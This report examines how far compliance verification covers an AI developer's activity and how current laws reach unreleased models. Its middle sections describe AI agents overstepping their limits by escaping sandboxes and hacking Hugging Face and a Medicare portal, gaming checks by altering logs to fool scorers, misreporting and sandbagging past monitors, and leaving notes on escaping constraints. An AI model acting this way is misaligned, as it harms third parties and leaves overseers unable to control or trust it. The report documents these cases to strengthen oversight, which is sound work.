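# How Much of an AI Developer's Activity Compliance Verification Can Cover

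## What it means to verify compliance, and what coverage is

In verification, someone independent of a party gathers and judges evidence on whether that party keeps to a rule or commitment. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the party is usually a company that develops AI models or a state that hosts such companies, and the rule may come from a statute, a voluntary accord or a treaty. A developer can also report on itself. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a role for self-reporting in the early stages of a scheme, but holds that it does not replace outside checks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that such checks serve to detect violations, deter them, and let an honest party show that it is honest.

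How well checks serve any of these purposes depends on their coverage, which is the share of all rule-relevant activity that they could have reached.

### The parts of a verification claim

Suppose a rule requires an AI developer to test each model after a large training run (the long computation that produces the model) and before the model goes into wide use. The test checks whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer declares ten training runs for the year, and a regulator's inspectors examine all ten and find that every description is true and every test was done. But the developer also carried out an eleventh run that it didn't declare, and the inspectors never looked for it.

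The testing requirement is the rule. The developer is the Prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and the regulator is the Verifier, the party that checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The rule applies to a set of activities, here all eleven large runs, and the inspectors checked the ten that were declared. It is true that those ten runs complied, but the inspectors can't conclude that the developer complied, because they have no evidence on the eleventh run.

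The Prover may be a company or, under a treaty, a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The same government will often also act as Verifier towards the other parties. Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could reach the Verifier, which rules out promises about beliefs and intentions. A verifiable rule can still fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a Verifier might establish that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but the model could still be dangerous.

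Correctness means that what the Prover declared is true, and completeness means that the Prover declared everything it should have. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, and financial auditors use it too. In the example, the inspectors established correctness for all ten declared runs, but rechecking those runs would not have helped them find the undeclared eleventh. Completeness is a claim that something does not exist, and Harack and colleagues point out that this is much harder to prove than a claim that something does. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to demonstrate that it lacks one.

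Coverage measures the shortfall, but the figure depends on what is counted. By number of runs, the inspectors covered 10 of 11, or about 91%. Now suppose each declared run took 10^25 arithmetical operations and the undeclared one took 10^26. The declared runs then account for 10^26 of 2 × 10^26 operations, so coverage by computation is 50%. The inspectors would put it at 100%, because they know of only the ten declared runs and so leave the developer's undeclared activity out of the total.

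Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips show how much the choice of measure can matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that housed only 15%. It searched for large sites visible in public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence services should do better, but a Verifier may still know who owns a chip without knowing which facility to inspect.

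Coverage also differs from detection probability, which is the chance that the checks reveal a violation if one has occurred. If the inspectors had picked three of the ten declared runs at random, coverage would have been the same, because they could have picked any of the ten. But they would have had only a 30% chance of finding a single false declaration among the ten, even if inspecting a run always revealed whether its declaration was false.

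### What developers do, and on what machines

The example treats a training run as a neater unit than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result. An important part of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Along the way developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and each can be run as a model. They also alternate training with evaluation, which tests what the model can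 do and how it behaves. Finally they combine the model with other software and deploy it, either internally, for the company's own work, or externally, to customers or the public, which is called a release.

These stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Such a model is being trained, evaluated and used at the same time. Developers also continue to fine-tune models after release, and they may keep variants that no customer sees.

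Researchers disagree over how to define internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems available only inside the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The broader definition is safer for verification because a company does not stop using a model internally when it starts selling access to it.

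An AI chip is a processor designed to efficiently perform the operations that AI needs. A server holds several of these chips, a cluster is made up of many connected servers, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Compute is the computation used to train or run AI. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

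Most verification proposals focus on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the reasons: frontier models require it, large amounts of it are hard to conceal, chips can't be copied like files, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data, algorithms and electricity are worse targets for verification. Data and algorithms fit on a small disk, as Baker and colleagues observe, and electricity has too many other uses. But tracking compute can miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and obtains much of its ability for far less compute. Such activity can matter a great deal to a rule's purpose and barely register in an account of large computations.

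### Four things a Verifier has to establish

In a working paper for the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues derive the task of verification from the single goal of showing that every large-scale use of AI compute obeys the rules. This goal is met if every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses. The Verifier therefore has four subgoals: to rule out false declarations, truthful declarations of uses that break the rules, undeclared uses on clusters it knows about, and undeclared uses on clusters it does not know about.

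| Subgoal | What the Verifier has to establish | How a developer could fail it | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The Prover described its declared uses accurately | It reports a smaller training run than it carried out | Correctness |
| 1.B | The declared uses have the properties the rule demands | It truthfully reports a run on prohibited biological data | Correctness |
| 2.A | No undeclared large-scale uses run on declared clusters | It fits an eleventh run in between the declared jobs | Completeness |
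| 2.B | No undeclared clusters exist that could serve for a violation | It carries out the eleventh run at a site unknown to the Verifier | Completeness |

Strictly, correctness is Subgoal 1.A alone, which is how Baker and colleagues relate it to the nuclear practice they started from. Subgoal 1.B belongs with it because it also covers only what the Prover has declared, and because a developer who declares a run usually claims that the run was lawful. Subgoals 2.A and 2.B divide completeness by location, but this boundary must be drawn carefully because an undeclared cluster may be inside a data centre that the Verifier has already visited.

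The logic is sound if a Verifier completes every subgoal perfectly, which no Verifier will. What happens when one of them is weak? A Prover who means to cheat needs only one way through, and will choose the one with the least risk. Baker and colleagues therefore put the detection probability of the whole arrangement at roughly that of its weakest subgoal:

P(detection) ≈ min(P₁.A, P₁.B, P₂.A, P₂.B)

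With invented values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the result is 0.20, the lowest of the four, and better inspection of declared runs would not raise it. This approximation assumes that the Prover can identify the weak point and exploit it as easily as any other. It also leaves out a Prover who splits a violation, for example between the spare hours of a declared cluster and a hidden cluster, so that each half is below the size at which the Verifier starts to look. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall threshold.

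The framework is meant to cover only "large-scale" activity, which means the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Completeness applies only above that threshold, so a Verifier who achieved it could still know nothing of a small but harmful use of a powerful model. Baker and colleagues accept this limit partly because a much lower threshold would be intrusive. 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 AI chips of the same generation, so a rule that covered tens of chips would soon reach consumer hardware.

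Not every rule needs all four subgoals. A cap on how much compute a company may own does not restrict how the compute is used, so Subgoal 2.B is enough. If a company promises to serve its customers the model it advertises and not a cheaper one, Subgoal 1.A is enough, because it does not matter what else the company runs. Broad prohibitions, such as a rule that none of a developer's large models may pose an unmanageable risk, require all four.

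Technical proposals often address only some of the listed subgoals, which is legitimate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records traces of all data entering and leaving a data centre, for later comparison with the declared work. The design addresses Subgoals 1.A and 2.A but not 1.B or 2.B. If it works, a Verifier could conclude that the Prover runs nothing undeclared in that cluster, but would learn nothing about any other cluster.

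Other researchers divide the problem differently but arrive at much the same distinction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 possible mechanisms by target, with separate groups for covert projects, declared organisations and declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and searching for hidden capacity, which in effect splits Subgoal 2.B between future and existing chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to known facilities. They argue that the search for hidden capacity will also be the first part to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites are hard to tell apart from the many ordinary buildings around them. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles, so it may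 well overstate how feasible it is to monitor known sites, where a Verifier depends on being given access.

### Four ways to miss an activity

The inspectors could have missed the eleventh run for any of four reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, satellite imagery could help them find a secret data centre, but if the law exempted the run, the rule itself would have to be redrafted.

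The rule may not apply to the eleventh run. If the run used slightly less compute than the threshold, or if the law covers only released models and the developer kept this one in-house, the developer has not broken the rule. Kwon and Casper examined four regulatory frameworks (those of the European Union, California and New York, and a proposed US federal act) and found that all of them are unclear, to differing degrees, about how far their obligations apply to systems used internally. The definition of coverage therefore includes activity that is relevant to a rule, even if the rule does not apply to it. A developer can comply fully with a rule while coverage, measured against the rule's purpose, is low.

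In other cases, the Verifier knows about the run and asks to examine it, but the Prover refuses. Even a compliant Prover may refuse, because Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security: the access that would prove compliance also exposes secrets unrelated to the rule. According to an account they cite, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. An AI developer has its model weights to protect. Baker and colleagues propose technology that runs an agreed test on confidential material and reveals little more than whether the material passed. If the Verifier still can't get access, it at least knows what it did not see and can record a scope limitation, which is an auditor's statement that it could not obtain evidence needed for a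 conclusion.

A check can also come at the wrong time. Inspectors who test a checkpoint learn little about the model that results from three more months of reinforcement learning. But if they wait for the release, the company's own staff will already be using the model. Kwon and Casper think the problem is worse for internal systems, which can change continuously because they have no customers demanding stable versions. More frequent checks help, but Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, the cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed of the results.

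Finally, the developer may hide an activity that it was required to declare. The Verifier cannot list a hidden run as an exception, as it would a refused one, because it does not know the run exists. Testing the developer's public products will not help much, since those tests do not cover models that the public cannot use. Users, journalists and competitors can provide information about a released system. Kwon and Casper find that these outside signals are missing for internal systems, and that regulators have no reliable way of their own to learn which systems exist. The proposed federal act would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

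## AI activity that happens before or without a public release

An evaluator who tests a model at release examines one set of weights, with one set of safeguards, on one date. By then the developer may have trained many other versions, run some of them with the safeguards removed, and used the model to work on its own code. A model that is never released never reaches this test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the interval between first internal use and a possible release at weeks or months. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. That figure is a lower bound for a single model, so it can't show what is typical.

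In 2026 several AI systems that the public could not use broke into outside computers or posted material where they shouldn't have. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI. OpenAI searched its old records for such cases and other developers may not have, so this doesn't prove that its models behave worse than others.

### Checkpoints still in training

In much of today's reinforcement learning, the model acts as an agent that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code without a person directing each step. Developers confine this activity to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. If a sandbox fails, a partly trained model can reach outside systems.

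On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert had that priority, staff took much longer than they were supposed to. An evaluation of the final model could not have caught the event, because that model did not exist yet. At most, it might have found the same tendency later.

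Training leaves a detailed record, including saved weights, tasks, rewards and transcripts. The transcripts often contain the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons towards an answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of what a search of these records can recover. In one training run, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Someone who received only the final weights could not reconstruct that history.

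### Test variants with reduced safeguards

Testers often remove a model's safeguards because they can't measure how well it could attack a computer if it refuses to try. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the fear that a malicious employee, or an outsider who broke in, could use such a model for a large cyberattack.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had intended the agents to work separately and offline, but agents in its training runs had been leaving each other messages since 12 May. From 11 July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no malicious person involved. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios'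 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR after six days' work at OpenAI, found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

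OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. A declaration can therefore be incomplete without any intent to deceive. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July to declare every incident involving its models, an honest answer would have left this one out.

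An evaluation before release might not have caught the attack. An internal-only research model drove most of it, and OpenAI never intended to release that model, so no release would have triggered a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part, but a test of the version customers use could easily have been reassuring, because that version is much safer than the one used in the attack. OpenAI later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

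The tests left plenty of records, including about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI gave the METR team, but these records may not be wholly trustworthy. The agents put much effort into altering their own activity logs to fool the software that scored them. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. A Verifier who relies on a developer's logs would need to know whether the agents could have changed them.

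The Australian government learned of another case nearly three months after it happened. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first read the message the following afternoon.

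The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion either. An evaluation at release would have come too late to prevent the breach. To reveal the tendency behind it, the evaluator would have had to give the model similar research tasks with its safeguards off and access to real websites, which would have risked another breach.

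Outside testers had the same difficulty. OpenAI (2026) describes 19 events in which models went beyond the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had authorised them to attack. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. At Irregular, a security testing firm, a configuration error connected a test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same address as the fictional target.

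Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios. The evaluations exposed this behaviour only because the models attacked real targets during them.

### Models in use inside the company

Staff may use a model for months on tasks that no evaluator thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model also posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in a public contest on the same task had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

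OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed this and other failures. They were built around shorter tasks, and because earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, OpenAI had little reason to test what a more persistent model would do. The same evaluations would probably have missed the problem at release. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, and restored limited access under closer monitoring. The new evaluations might well catch a similar failure, but OpenAI could write them only because internal use had exposed the problem.

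Internal use leaves session logs, and in this case it also left a public post. OpenAI still did not disclose the incident until 20 July, which by Transformer's count was apparently at least ten weeks after it happened.

### Agents that write the developer's code

Much internal use of AI now consists of building the next model. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An agent doing this work could cause harm without leaving the company's network. It could alter the numbers in an experiment, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end, and the damage might carry over into later models.

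The evidence for this danger is weaker than the evidence for the break-ins. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Leaving such notes is an attempt to influence later systems, but it isn't sabotage of research.

Code leaves a better record than most activity because developers' software stores each change. OpenAI also says that before July it was already monitoring the chains of thought in a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use. These records are hard to interpret, however, because a deliberately wrong figure can look exactly like an ordinary bug. Testing the finished model would not show whether an error was deliberate, because a test measures how the model behaves, not how its code was written. The result would also be unreliable if an agent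 had altered the code that runs the test.

### Models shelved before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of safety problems it had found in internal tests. In these tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

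A developer that shelves a model still has its weights and test results, but outsiders have no product to examine. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users, which suggests that a model could fall short of that bar and still be acceptable for internal work. A rule that requires an outside check only on release would not cover a shelved model.

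OpenAI had already moved one of its own checks earlier before it shelved the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as people intend and can block it before internal use begins.

### How long it took to find out

The cases differ greatly in how soon anyone recognised what had happened.

| Case | Time until the developer or tester recognised it | Time until disclosure |
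|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 83 days, to the agency concerned |
| GitHub post | Not published | At least ten weeks |
| UK AISI tests | Up to 3 days | Up to 10 days |
| Training run of 20 September | 15 minutes | 5 days |

The shortest delay came after OpenAI had extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the Hugging Face incident. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because it applies to the monitors in place after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

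Disclosure is separate from detection. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents under evaluation had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it. In its defence, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

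### Why a test of the final checkpoint may come too late

The incidents support earlier checks because the damage was done before any release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also supports earlier checks because of its concern about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not want and hides its intentions or abilities.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection at the final checkpoint only if it times its misbehavior well enough to avoid doing anything flagrant under supervision, and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model that meets both conditions by the end of training might not have met them halfway through. It might have schemed clumsily, or reasoned about scheming in plain words, until further training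 removed these signs. An assessor with access to intermediate checkpoints could catch it at that earlier stage.

The argument depends on scheming being easier to detect during training. Apollo Research thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain, and it accepts that neither approach would work if a model hid its scheming throughout. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen such models emerge in practice, so nobody knows how to test for them properly. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

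Some evidence suggests that final tests are becoming harder to trust. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that recognises a test could behave well in it and differently once deployed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can do so, but not that it is inclined to.

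Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment, each requiring something different from the developer. In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test intermediate versions of a model without seeing the training data. In a data inspection, they examine the training material and transcripts to find out whether training rewarded the behaviour they are worried about. For a process review, the developer keeps a log of the problems its staff saw during training and how they responded. For example, staff might repeatedly notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable ones. Each correction may be sensible, but together they can produce a model that only looks well behaved, and no test of its final weights would show how the corrections led to this.

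These assessments might not have stopped the July break-in. An assessor who reads transcripts a month later can establish what happened, but preventing a break-in requires monitoring that raises alerts within minutes and staff who act on them.

### Objections to checking earlier

Most internal testing harms nobody outside the company, as Transformer acknowledges. OpenAI's own review supports this, since it covered billions of runs and the company has disclosed only a few serious incidents. But the rarity of exceptions is not very reassuring when they affect third parties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares them to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and kills people on the ground.

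The rarity of harmful runs also affects how an outside assessor should look for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 runs in a billion caused outside harm. An assessor who read 100,000 runs chosen at random would expect to find 0.1 harmful runs on average, so would probably find none. The assessor would have to rely on automated monitoring of all the runs, or know where to look.

A more serious objection is that a developer may save too many checkpoints to test each one thoroughly. UK AISI suggests testing when there is reason to think risk has risen, such as when a model in training surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks or after a significant update. Apollo Research adds that assessors can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release as testing the final model does. Selective checks still depend on good judgement about risk. For example, a hacking test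 with reduced safeguards seems an obvious candidate for close monitoring, but OpenAI had left it out.

OpenAI makes a different argument, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do and that limited, monitored use reveals failures that tests miss. This matters for any rule that would forbid internal use until a model had passed every test. The GitHub case supports the argument, although it also shows that "limited" use can become publicly visible. The argument is compatible with requiring a test before internal use, as OpenAI has done, but not with treating a pass as sufficient.

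Verification can also put trade secrets at risk. Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk and information that someone could pass on in a few sentences. Rivals could use a large collection of raw chains of thought to copy a model's abilities, but the developer can keep the material on its own machines and restrict how much leaves them. An algorithmic idea is harder to protect because an assessor who has understood it cannot forget it. The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement, which financial auditors and security firms already work under.

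Apollo Research suggests that assessors build trust by starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Either option would expose less of the developer's current work but leave most of it unexamined. An early pilot could therefore show that the method is workable without providing much evidence about the models the developer is training now.

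## What current laws and voluntary accords bring into scope

Some laws now apply to AI that a company never releases, but they leave wide gaps. California and New York statutes explicitly mention internal use, but only for the very largest models. The European Union's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but lawyers disagree about whether its AI Act applies to a model that stays inside the company.

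### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers get a transition period for models that were already on the market in August 2025, so their duties depend partly on when they launched a model (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

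Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

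A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including its development, and to engage independent evaluators for each new model unless it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release.

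The Code requires two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes a company's procedures in general terms. A Model Report contains the detailed evaluation results for one model, but the company must provide it only when it places that model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model used only internally, regulators would mainly see the Framework and any reports of serious incidents. Regulators could then check that the company has a procedure for testing models, but not what the tests found. Signatories also set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could classify its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

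The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These evaluations could let it check a developer's account of a model against the model itself, but only if the Act applies to the model and the Office knows the model exists.

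### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using 10^26 FLOP or more. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

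New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. Registration identifies the companies to watch, but not which internal models they have. The Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

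Under both laws, a developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, which Kwon and Casper note could refer to how long or how much staff use the model, how deeply the company builds it into other systems, or how far the company relies on the results. Developers still have to publish a transparency report only when they give a third party access, so the public may learn nothing about a model the state knows about.

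Neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. The law can punish false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials receive the company's conclusions without the evaluation data behind them. Employees may be the best source of contrary evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and according to Kodama and Chen, California protects all employees who report violations of the law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent whistleblower provisions in the RAISE Act.

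### Audits and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, an outside check that the California and New York laws lack. However, an auditor who saw only released products would learn little about internal use.

Two California bills concern who should check AI developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither version would have forced a developer to open its internal systems, because certification under SB 813 was voluntary and enrolment under AB 1405 gave auditors no right to enter a company.

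On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A signatory that withheld a model from its auditor would violate the accord but not the law, so the outside assessments that companies have set up since the signing depend on the access each company agrees to give.

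| Instrument | Whom it covers and what triggers it | Internal use and unreleased models | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Disputed, with an exemption for purely scientific research | AI Office, which can run its own evaluations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
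| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Risk assessment during development, but a detailed report only at market placement | AI Office, plus external evaluators for most new models | Published July 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Yes, in confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services, without independent verification | January 2026 |
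| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with models linked to New York | Yes, in confidential summaries | A state office, without independent verification | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers subject to its annual audit | Depends on what the auditor may examine | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Developers that choose to seek certification | No duty to submit them | Private certifiers designated by the state | A bill in 2025 |
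| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | AI auditors | No duty on developers | The state, which would register auditors | A bill in 2025 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed voluntarily | No legal duty | External auditors and board committees | September 2026 |

### Whether the EU Act reaches internal systems

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the case for including internal systems in the Act's scope. The argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system built around it. A company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service. A developer that gives a model access to its code and computers has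 arguably built such a system. If staff in the EU use that system, the model would fall under the Act as though the company had sold it.

Apollo Research identifies other ways the Act might apply to internal use. Business use within the developer's own company might count as use on the EU market. EU-based staff who use the system might count as its "deployers", whom the Act also covers. The Act might also apply to a system run outside the EU if people in the EU use its output. An American developer could therefore fall under the Act by sending code written by an internal model to its engineers in Paris.

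Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research interprets this exemption narrowly, because recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. It also draws on EU chemicals law, where scientific research means small-scale work under controlled conditions that does not serve to develop a product. Under this reading, the exemption would cover a model built only to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps write the company's next commercial product.

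Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Apollo Research reads the exclusion as covering the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, a checkpoint that researchers are still testing would be exempt, but the exemption would end when staff began to rely on it for ordinary work. That moment may be difficult to identify because a model can be in training and in use at the same time.

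The opposing reading starts from Article 2(1)(a), the Act's first scope provision, which refers to placing general-purpose models on the market but mentions putting into service only for AI systems. On this reading, the omission is deliberate, and using a model internally does not bring it under the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model used only to write code for its successor is a development tool. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain, so recital 97 may be too weak a basis for extending the Act to internal use.

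Recital 97 also partly supports each side. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This makes Apollo Research's reading more convincing for models above 10^25 FLOP that staff use in their daily work. The case is much weaker for a checkpoint that has only been tested. Apollo Research itself calls the Act's application to internal systems an open question.

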